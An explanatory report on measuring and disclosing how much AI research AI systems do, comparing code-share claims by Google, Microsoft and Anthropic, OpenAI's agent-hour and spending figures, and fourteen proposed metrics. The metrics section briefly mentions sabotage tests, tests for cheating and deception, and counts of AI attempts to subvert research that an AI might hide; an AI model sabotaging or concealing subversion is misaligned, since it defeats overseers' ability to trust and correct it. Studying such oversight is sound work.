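# Measuring and disclosing how much AI research is done by AI systems

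## What it means to say AI did part of the research

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. The systems write and debug code, monitor experiments and help to analyse the results. They do much of this work as agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The practice matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No company has reached the far end of this trend, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help.

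It is hard for people outside AI companies to tell how much AI research is done by AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies. Those releases contain plenty of numbers, but the numbers measure different things, so "AI did most of the work" can be true by one measure and false by another.

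### The stages of the work

AI research includes all work to develop and improve AI systems, including safety research. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work, and their accounts fitted a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper led from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divided the cycle into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

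Suppose a researcher is working on sparse attention. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another, and sparse attention is a version that needs less computation. The researcher first guesses that some variant will save computing power with little loss of accuracy, and decides to test it before other ideas. They then design the experiment, which involves writing code that swaps the new mechanism into an existing model, fixing the bugs, and choosing the data and tests. To run the experiment, they spread the job over many machines and step in when something crashes. Finally, they compare the results with those of the old version and decide whether to drop the idea, adjust it or try it on a larger model.

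These stages take very unequal amounts of time. Owen's interviewees thought hypotheses and planning were vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging were just as necessary and took up much of their time, even for senior people. Their estimates varied widely. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, and estimated that an AI able to do such work alone would automate 60% of their time. Another estimated that the same job would take hours or days in a project of several months. The interviews predate today's agents, so the proportions have surely shifted. But the imbalance means AI can take over most of the hours while people still make most of the choices, which explains much of what follows.

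Toner and colleagues divide AI research into scientist tasks (forming hypotheses, ranking ideas, allocating computing power) and engineer tasks (writing code, fixing bugs, keeping experiments running). Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides it more finely, listing more than sixty tasks. Definitions of AI research also differ. Toner and colleagues count only work that improves what AI systems can do, including the design of better chips, while Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. Two companies that use different definitions will report different percentages for identical work.

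### Why anyone wants a figure

One reason to measure AI's share of research is to see how fast AI is improving, and whether better models are doing more of the research and so producing better models sooner. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where some participants expected rapid acceleration and others expected an early plateau. Most accepted that extreme acceleration was possible, and that it could happen inside companies with few visible effects until late. The workshop also raised the problem that both sides can explain away contrary evidence. Someone who expects fast progress can blame AI's failure at a task on poor software tools, while someone who expects slow progress can say that a newly automated task was one of the easy ones. Better figures may therefore not settle the argument, though the participants still wanted them.

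Oversight is another reason. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, because agents leave detailed logs and free up human hours for checking. But agents also produce more code and experiments than people can read, and researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that a count of AI's contribution can't answer alone.

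The most pressing demand for a definition comes from proposals to restrain AI-driven development. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for an immediate limit on the use of recursive self-improvement (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). Nobody can check compliance with such a limit until someone defines what to count. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, has proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). OpenAI favours requiring companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

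Companies' own safety policies already contain some limits, which differ greatly depending on the quantity measured. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold based on the speed of progress, met when AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's is based on help to individuals and refers to a model as useful as a capable mid-career engineer assigned to every researcher. Applying such thresholds is also difficult. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

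### Four quantities that people confuse

*Share of output* is the fraction of a product that AI made. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026.

*Share of effort* is the fraction of the work that AI put in, or that it saved people from doing. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore did about 76% of all hours worked if an hour of an agent's running time counts the same as an hour of a person's, though there is no particular reason to assume it does.

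*Degree of autonomy* is how far AI carries out the work without human direction. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). On the scale Anthropic borrowed from Epoch AI, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 adds that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy, and that over 90% of that work reached at least the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

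*Effect on progress* is how much faster AI systems improve than they would without AI's help. It is a ratio, not a share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure this at a single company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

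Within about half a year, Anthropic had figures of over 80%, 26%, zero and "about twice", none of which contradicts the others. But such figures quickly get distorted when people repeat them. The website The State of AI describes how Anthropic's 80% of code was retold as 80% of engineers having moved to agents, which is a claim about how a company organises its staff and does not follow from the original.

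### A ten-person team

A hypothetical example shows how far the quantities can diverge even when everyone counts honestly and hides nothing. Ten people each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. They spend 200 hours coding and the other 200 choosing what to test, planning, reading results and talking to each other.

Suppose a project takes a team 400 hours, half of them spent coding, and AI then makes the coding five times faster. Coding now takes 40 hours and the other work still takes 200, so the project takes the team 240 hours. AI writes 90% of the lines of code, and agents run for a total of 720 hours, with several running at once. People still make every decision about what to try and what to keep.

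| What one counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of lines of code | 90 of every 100 lines | 90% |
| AI's share of hours worked | 720 ÷ (720 + 240) | 75% |
| Share of human time saved | (400 − 240) ÷ 400 | 40% |
| AI's share of decisions | 0 of all decisions | 0% |
| Speed-up of the team's work | 400 ÷ 240 | 1.67 times |

The 40% and the 1.67 express the same fact. If a job needs only 60% of the former hours, the team can do 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as much in the same time. If the team kept working 400 hours a week, it would complete 1.67 weeks' worth of work, the agents would run for 1,200 hours, and the percentages in the table would not change.

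Small changes affect some rows but not others. If the agents write twice as much code for the same purpose, AI's share of lines rises to 95%, but the team gains nothing. If a new model does the same job in half the running time, agent-hours fall to 360 and AI's share of hours drops from 75% to 60%, even though the AI has improved. Even if coding took no human time, the team would go only twice as fast as before AI, because the other 200 hours would remain. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts left unimproved limit the overall gain.

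If AI also took over the choice of experiments, and that choice had taken 10 of the team's hours each week, human time saved would rise from 40% to 42.5% and the speed-up from 1.67 to 1.74. Both increases are small, but to a reader who cares about human control, AI choosing every experiment would matter more than any other change.

The speed-up also measures only how quickly the team works, not how quickly AI systems improve. They would improve 1.67 times faster only if the team's hours were the sole constraint, but experiments also need computing power. OpenAI expects the overall pace of its research to lag behind its measures of agent use for similar reasons.

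### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues have drawn up the fullest list of what companies and outsiders could track. It contains 14 metrics in four groups, and many of them concern oversight or progress more than AI's share of the work.

Five of the measures are experimental. The first is AI's scores on tests of research skills. The second compares how AI alone, people alone and mixed teams do on the same tasks. In the third, researchers tell an AI to sabotage a project and count how often the company's safeguards catch it. The fourth tests for misaligned behaviour, such as cheating or deceiving. The fifth is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. Test scores have the advantage of being available before a company puts a model to work. But tests are tidier than real research, and the questions may appear in a model's training data.

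Two metrics rely on staff surveys. The first covers how staff use AI and how much they say it speeds them up, and the second covers how far AI took part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a large training run. Surveys are easy to run, but the answers are subjective, and people who grow used to a tool may stop noticing what it does for them.

Three of the measures are operational, meaning that they record the work as it happens. They track how researchers divide their time, as logged by software; how many AI-produced results have defects, compared with how closely people reviewed them; and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The subversion count would be too low if an AI hid its attempts well.

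The last four are organisational. They cover the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power among activities, the capital share (computing costs as a percentage of all research spending), and lists of what AI systems may do without approval. Accountants already hold most of the data for the capital share, so it is one of the easiest to produce. But it is ambiguous, because it rises when AI replaces labour and also when chips become more expensive or a company decides on a bigger training run.

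Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that metrics are more useful in combination. For example, more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions may be harmless by itself, but it would be alarming if the defect rate in AI-produced work were also rising. Chan and colleagues also describe a problem that combining metrics does not fully solve. Research could be automated nearly everywhere and still be held up by one human activity, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show a high level of automation while progress continued at an ordinary pace. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically but change the metrics only slightly.

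### Who gains from a high figure, and who from a low one

The companies collect most of these data themselves, and they have a stake in the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so it is good advertising for them to say that their AI writes nearly all of their code. A firm that sells shares has a similar reason to appear far ahead. Chan and colleagues expect companies to publish strong test results for marketing and recruitment and to leave out weak ones. They also note that a finding that people with AI far outperform AI alone could embarrass a company that markets autonomous agents.

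A company that faces a limit on automation has a reason to report a low figure. Chan and colleagues warn that firms could understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that individual researchers may play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their own reputations. The same company may also want to report a high figure to customers. The ten-person team could truthfully tell customers "90%" and a regulator "0%" by using different measures. A disclosure rule that lets the company choose the measure therefore encourages this kind of selective reporting.

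Fixing the measure in advance raises the problem known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, but adds that it does not reward staff for lines written, which is a fair reason to treat the count as some evidence. A legal cap on AI-written code would remove that reason, because engineers could retype or lightly rework the AI's code to stay under the cap while the research carried on as before. A cap on agent-hours would favour faster models over slower ones that do the same work. A rule that people must make the decisions could easily be met on paper by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends.

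## Counting code: executives' claims from 2024 to 2026

Most public statistics on how much work AI does at technology companies are counts of code, mainly because code is easy to count. Companies keep it in repositories that record each change and who submitted it, so they can calculate a percentage without having to ask employees. Executives have quoted such percentages on earnings calls and at conferences since 2024, usually without explaining what they divided by what.

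The percentages also tend to cover all of a company's software. Google's figure includes the code behind Search, Maps and YouTube as well as the code that trains its AI models, so even a perfect count would not measure AI's share of Google's AI research.

### Google and Microsoft

Google has given the longest run of figures. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2024), told investors that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" and that engineers then review and accept it. Six months later, on the *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) of Alphabet, Google's parent company, he restated the old figure as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and gave the new one as "well over 30%".

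Those two descriptions of the 25% are not equivalent. "Generated" means that a model wrote a quarter of the code, whereas if a quarter of the code "involves" accepted suggestions, a 200-line change might count in full because an engineer accepted one suggested line. In the trade press, CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) gave a third version that counts people rather than code, reporting that more than 30% of Google's employees were accepting AI-suggested code.

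Answering a question about costs on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi spoke of "nearly half of all code generated by AI". In April 2026, Pichai announced that 75% of new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). By then, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026), Google's engineers were supervising teams of agents rather than prompting an AI for each piece of code.

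Google's figures of 25, 30, 50 and 75 percent may not be comparable. Pichai and Ashkenazi gave no formula with any of them, and the tools changed so much in those eighteen months that Google may well have changed how it counts.

Microsoft's figure is vaguer. On stage with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on 29 April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave an estimate of "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos today", with some projects "probably all written by software", according to GeekWire. Read literally, this covers all the code Microsoft holds, old and new, which would be a surprisingly large amount. If a repository of ten million lines grows by a million lines in a year and AI writes every new line, AI still accounts for only 9% of the total. Nadella probably meant new code, or the code of certain projects. "Written by software" is also broader than "written by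 AI", since ordinary programs have generated code for decades. The coverage left out most of Nadella's hedging. Crouse (2025), in *20% to 30% of Our Code Was Written by AI*, reported that AI tools had generated as much as 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories.

Zuckerberg had no comparable number for Meta, though Semafor reports that a year later Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by mid-2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports two larger claims by other executives, both about code beyond a single company. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the firms in its Winter 2025 group. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, forecast that AI would write 95% of all code within five years.

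### Amodei's forecast and Anthropic's count

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. Amodei expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". People who repeat the second, more tentative prediction often leave out the "may be". Amodei also said that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, so the 90% figure covered only the writing of code, not the rest of a programmer's job.

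Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In context he seems to have meant programming in general, and on that reading the prediction failed. Sonar, a software company, surveyed technology professionals who had all used AI at work in the past year. The 979 who estimated how much of their 2025 code AI had "generated or significantly assisted" gave an average of 42%, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*. Both the sample and the wording inflate that figure, yet it is less than half of what Amodei predicted. In autumn 2025, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, about the prediction. Claude graded it F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, though its 40% is close to Sonar's 42%.

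The forecast came closer to being true at Anthropic itself. In September 2025 Amodei put Claude's share of the company's code at "70, 80, 90%", and in October he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held "on many teams" but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase in October 2025. According to the post, a minority of teams had reached 90%, and the company-wide share might also be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included every script that anybody had found useful once. Redwood Research expected the forecast to come true, on a reasonable definition, nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it.

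In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that Claude wrote all of Cherny's code and "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company. Four months later, Anthropic measured the share at "more than 80%".

Anthropic explains part of the gap in a footnote. Its leaders' public estimate of "90% or more" includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. According to the footnote, the 80% is also on the low side because the company's system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and because the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated files that no human wrote. If such files made up 10% of merged lines, a Claude share of 81% of all merged lines would be 90% of the lines written by Claude or a person.

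Both numbers appeared in headlines based on the same document. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, and The Next Web's was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Neither is wrong, but a reader who saw both could reasonably think one was mistaken.

For Anthropic, Amodei's forecast was at least a few months too early. The gap is hard to measure more exactly because he gave no definition and the company's two figures fall on either side of 90%. The change was still very fast. Anthropic says Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025, one month before the forecast.

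### How to compute a code share

A code share is a fraction, and a company has to make several choices before it can calculate one. Google's engineers have published theirs. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, defined the share of code that AI completed as:

accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + manually typed characters)

The accepted characters come from code completion, which suggests how to continue a line while an engineer types. By this formula, AI accounted for 50% of characters in June 2024, four months before Pichai's "more than a quarter". Google's engineers had not halved their use of AI in those months, so the two figures must have measured different things.

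One likely difference is pasted text, which the 2024 formula left out. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports AI's share over four weeks of March 2025 both ways, for the same engineers and suggestions. The share was 28.7% with pasted characters in the denominator, apart from very long pastes and whole files, and 70.6% without any pasted characters. Together, these results imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 were accepted suggestions, 12 were typed by hand and 59 were pasted. The lower figure is close to what Pichai told investors that April, which suggests that Google counted pasted text in some way in its public number, though Google has not confirmed this.

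Either version can be justified, because excluding pasted text shows who composed the new text and including it shows where all the text came from. But some pasted text may have come from a chatbot, and the formula that includes pastes counts that text as not written by AI.

The claims count different units of code. Google's published formula counts suggested characters when an engineer accepts them, even if the engineer deletes them a minute later. Anthropic counts lines that remain when the code is merged, which is closer to what a company ends up using. Others count commits, the batches of changes that a programmer saves together. The Next Web reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of public commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but a commit can contain one line or thousands. Merged changes also vary in size, and anyone counting them must decide how much AI-written code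 a change must contain before it counts.

Code completion finishes what an engineer has begun to write, while an agent may write the whole file from a one-sentence request. Adding the two together treats them as the same kind of contribution. Google's 50% share in 2024 consisted entirely of completion, so it is not a sign of autonomous AI.

*The denominator.* To report the share of code written by AI, a company has to decide which code to count in the total. Repositories hold tests, documentation, configuration files, and files that ordinary programs generate, such as lists of the exact version of every component. One updated list can add thousands of lines. The company also has to decide whether to count code that never enters the repository. AI research produces a lot of this code, because a researcher may write a script to plot one result and then throw it away.

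The share of code credited to AI depends partly on how a company tracks authorship. A code editor can log accepted suggestions, and an agent can label the changes it submits, but code that someone copies from a chat window may leave no record of its origin. Anthropic's staff copied code this way before Claude Code existed, so part of the jump from low single digits may come from Claude's code becoming traceable. Code with mixed authorship is even harder to attribute. If Claude drafts a 40-line function and an engineer changes ten of the lines, Claude gets credit for 40 lines under a rule that credits whoever first wrote each line, 30 under one that credits whoever last changed it, and none under one that credits whoever submitted the change. Anthropic does not explain in its footnote which rule it uses.

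### One repository, four percentages

A hypothetical research team's repository gains 10,000 lines in a month. Ordinary software generates 4,000 of those lines without any AI, and agents write 3,000. Engineers produce the remaining 3,000 in their editors, where code completion supplies half of the text. The team also accumulates 14,000 lines of one-off scripts that it never merges, 13,500 of them written by agents.

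| Rule | Calculation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' lines among all merged lines | 3,000 ÷ 10,000 | 30% |
| The same, without automatically produced files | 3,000 ÷ 6,000 | 50% |
| The same, with code completion credited to AI | 4,500 ÷ 6,000 | 75% |
| The same, with one-off scripts included | 18,000 ÷ 20,000 | 90% |

Every rule in the table is defensible, and companies have used rules similar to most of them. Counting merged changes would widen the range further. If agents wrote 40 of the team's 200 merged changes from start to finish, and 190 contained at least one accepted suggestion, AI's share would be 20% by the first count and 95% by the second.

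The team could also appear to make rapid progress without changing how it worked, by moving down the table one row each quarter and announcing the new number. An outsider could not distinguish this from real change unless the team published its counting rule with its number and, whenever it changed the rule, published the old series alongside the new one.

### Eight times as much code per engineer

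Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per person, a measure that does not depend on deciding who wrote which line. One problem is that the baseline changes within *When AI builds itself*. The body of the document compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, but a passage near the top compares today's output with the average for 2021 to 2025.

These two figures cannot both be exactly eight, because Anthropic says that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, which makes the average for 2021 to 2025 higher than the 2024 level. The size of the error depends on how quickly output rose. METR researcher Kwa (2026), who used the figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. If output climbed steadily through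 2025 to reach 2.5 times the old level, the five-year average would be about 1.15 times that level, and output at eight times the 2024 level would be about seven times the average. The discrepancy is small and probably just loose wording, but the choice of baseline will matter more as time passes. The same output is only 3.2 times the level in the last quarter of 2025.

Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer" in one place and to engineers "on average" in another. Kwa treats it as a mean, which can be far from typical. If nine of ten engineers doubled their output and the tenth, who runs agents day and night, produced 62 times as much as before, mean output would rise eightfold while the typical engineer's output only doubled.

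Output per engineer also depends on who counts as an engineer. Anthropic's chart divides the code by "active contributors", meaning everyone who has submitted code in the past twelve months. Sales staff who start writing a little code because of AI would lower the average, and it would rise if occasional contributors stopped, even though nobody had become more productive. Suppose 80 regular engineers write 99,000 lines and 20 occasional contributors write 1,000. Once the occasional contributors are no longer counted, output per person rises by 24%. Kwa considers a large shift of this kind unlikely at Anthropic, and it would have to be enormous to explain much of an eightfold rise.

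A before-and-after comparison can't separate AI's effect from that of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as new products and different staff. A Google study by Tabachnyk and colleagues compared how output changed over the same months for about 36,000 Google developers who took up an AI editing tool during 2024 and about 18,000 who did not. Those who took up the tool submitted 17.5% more changes per month than they otherwise would have. Unlike Anthropic's figure of eight, this estimate rests on a comparison group, but Tabachnyk and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have adopted the tool just as they entered a busy spell of coding. The tool was also far weaker than today's agents, so the result can't be used to estimate the size of the effect at Anthropic in 2026.

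### Longer code and less valuable code

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity rather than quality. One reason is that AI may need more lines to do the same job. The best evidence comes from METR's early 2025 trial, in which experienced developers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without it. Kwa estimates that the ten developers who completed both kinds of task added 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), but describes this central estimate as "sketchy".

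If the central estimate held at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold, with a range of 3.1 to 6.6 across the interval. The same correction applies to Claude's share of the code. Suppose Claude writes 80 of every 100 lines but needs 1.83 lines where a person would need one. Its 80 lines are then equivalent to about 44 human lines, compared with the 20 that people write, so Claude does 69% of the work rather than 80%, with a range of 61% to 77%.

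These corrections are rough because they are based on only ten developers, whose tools are now nearly two years old. The trial also compared tasks rather than lines, so the tasks with AI included some human code. Some of the extra lines may have added useful tests or features.

Kwa also gives a good reason to think that wordiness explains only part of the rise. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Newer models do not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced, so the later rise from 2.5 to eight times must be mostly additional code. But Kwa concedes that engineers who produce more code have less time to read it, and code that nobody reads can get wordier without anyone noticing.

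However, the additional code may not be valuable. When code is easy to produce, people ask for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents work, a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Redwood Research likewise points out that easily produced, low-value code raises AI's share of the code while hardly raising what the engineers achieve.

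Some of this work was clearly useful. According to Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But no one at Anthropic had been willing to spend four years on these fixes, so they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, and counting them as four years saved overstates the gain.

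Kwa tries to set a minimum value for such code. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on these extras. If they sensibly choose to spend an hour on extras instead of core code, the extras they produce must be worth at least as much as the core code they gave up. Those extras would have taken up to 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour of core coding. This is a very low minimum, and the argument holds only if people choose their tasks for the good of the project. Kwa admits that some of them may just enjoy producing code with AI.

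Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty with data it already has by taking a sample of merged changes, measuring how much they can be shortened without losing any function, and checking how many are still in use six months later. Both checks would be imperfect, but each would be more informative than another total of lines of code.

### Ways to raise or lower the figure

A company that wants a high figure has many options, most of which require no false statement:

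- It can include scripts, experiments and other code that never reaches the shared codebase.
- It can leave pasted text and automatically produced files out of the denominator.
- It can credit a whole change to AI because the change contains one accepted suggestion.
- It can count suggestions when engineers accept them, before anyone edits or deletes them.
- It can make suggestions appear faster or more often. Tabachnyk and colleagues raised AI's share of characters by 41% in relative terms by changing how Google's editor stored and reused suggestions.
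- It can press staff to use AI. Google ties AI use to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, and a target like Meta's has a similar effect.
- It can let agents write long-winded code, or have them clear a backlog of trivial jobs shortly before the count.
- It can quote its most automated team and let listeners assume that the rest of the company is similar.
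- For output per engineer, it can choose a low baseline or drop occasional contributors from the count.

A company that wants a low figure can do much the same in reverse:

- It can keep automatically produced files in the denominator, where they count as "not AI".
- It can exclude code completion and count only what agents submit.
- It can treat code that staff paste from a chatbot as their own.
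- It can credit each line to whoever touched it last, so that a light edit or a change of formatting turns AI's code into a person's.
- It can report AI's share of all the code it holds, which years of older human work will keep low.
- It can leave the gaps in its attribution system unrepaired.
- It can report an average for the whole company when its AI researchers rely on agents far more than other staff do.

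## Counting agent use: hours, tokens and compute

Counts of code miss work that produces no code, such as watching a training run for crashes or reading its results. A company can capture more of this work by counting how long its agents run, how much text they process or how much computing power they use. These figures measure the resources used in research and may be a poor guide to its results.

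### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published a detailed set of such figures on 6 September 2026. The best known is 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour day a person worked, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked.

Popular AI (2026) warns in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure sounds close to a claim that research has become three times faster, but running time doesn't measure the speed of research. OpenAI has also used the figure commercially, in *The work now within reach*, an essay on what businesses can gain from its models.

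OpenAI also measures spending. By mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (running trained models), and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are what outside developers would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI, so a price cut would lower them even if usage stayed the same. The two figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, well above the median, so heavy users may account for much of the 3.1. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported spending of up to $23,000 a day. That figure seems to describe the heaviest users, so comparing it with the earlier $7,000 does not give a growth rate.

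More of OpenAI's researchers now run four or more agents at once. The company counts the most agents each person ran at once that day, including sub-agents, which another agent starts to do part of its job. A researcher whose agent briefly starts five sub-agents therefore counts the same as one who supervises six agents all day. These counts may also overstate activity. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an analysis of usage data, found that people with several agents open spend most of their time with just one.

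Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew as the number rose, but OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a great deal over the period. More computing power would allow more experiments even without agents. The count also treats a ten-minute test and a week-long training run as equal, unless OpenAI weights them.

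OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's task list, and found that only a minimal fraction was high-level planning. This is weak evidence that people still do the planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Changes in technical support are a better sign of what agents have taken over than the usage data. Researchers now post fewer support requests in one of the main internal channels, and one support team has stopped holding office hours.

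### Success rates and human help

Running time includes failed work, so OpenAI also tried to measure how often its agents succeed. An AI classifier judged how each task ended, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July. By November, agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

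The September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 50 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 62.5%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 70%. Uncertain tasks may well fail more often than the rest, since success tends to leave clearer evidence, such as merged code.

People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An hour of agent time on such a task is therefore not an hour of independent work, and the 3.1 ratio doesn't measure how much help the agents needed.

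*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The drop could mean that agents needed less help or that people paid less attention. The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which favours the first explanation.

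### Six to one at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents at the company were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. This appears to be about twice OpenAI's ratio for the same month, but the two companies counted different things.

OpenAI's ratio covers its research organisation, while Anthropic's covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff. OpenAI counted most use of coding agents. Anthropic's six hours include only interactive agents, which an employee directs, not fully autonomous ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Adding the autonomous agents would raise Anthropic's ratio, and counting only researchers probably would too. 华尔街见闻 also reports that agents' hours first passed employees' hours at Anthropic in March, about three months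 before they did at OpenAI. But the March count included autonomous agents, so the dates don't show that Anthropic was ahead.

Waiting time could make an even larger difference. An interactive agent often stops to ask a question and does nothing until someone answers. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that Anthropic's agents spend more time waiting for people than working. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, agents are idle for 80% of an interactive session. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead attributes 80% of session delays, rather than 80% of the whole session, to waiting for people.

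If Dominguez is right and the six hours include waiting, agents worked for 1.2 hours per employee hour. If the six hours exclude waiting, agents had sessions open for 30 hours per employee hour. The same reported ratio could describe companies whose agents do very different amounts of work.

### Agent-hours for one project

A regulator might want to know how many agent-hours went into a project, such as developing a new model. To work this out, a company must decide when to count an agent's time, whether to include sub-agents and which project each hour belongs to.

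Suppose a researcher starts an agent at 9:00 to test four versions of an attention mechanism. The agent writes code for an hour, then asks a question that the researcher doesn't answer until noon. It then starts four sub-agents and waits while they work in parallel for two hours, each testing one version. From 14:00 to 15:00 the agent compares the results.

| What the clock counts | Calculation | Agent-hours |
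|---|---|---|
| Working time of the main agent | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Main agent's session from start to finish | 9:00 to 15:00 | 6 |
| Working time, including sub-agents | 2 + (4 × 2) | 10 |
| Whole session, including sub-agents | 6 + (4 × 2) | 14 |

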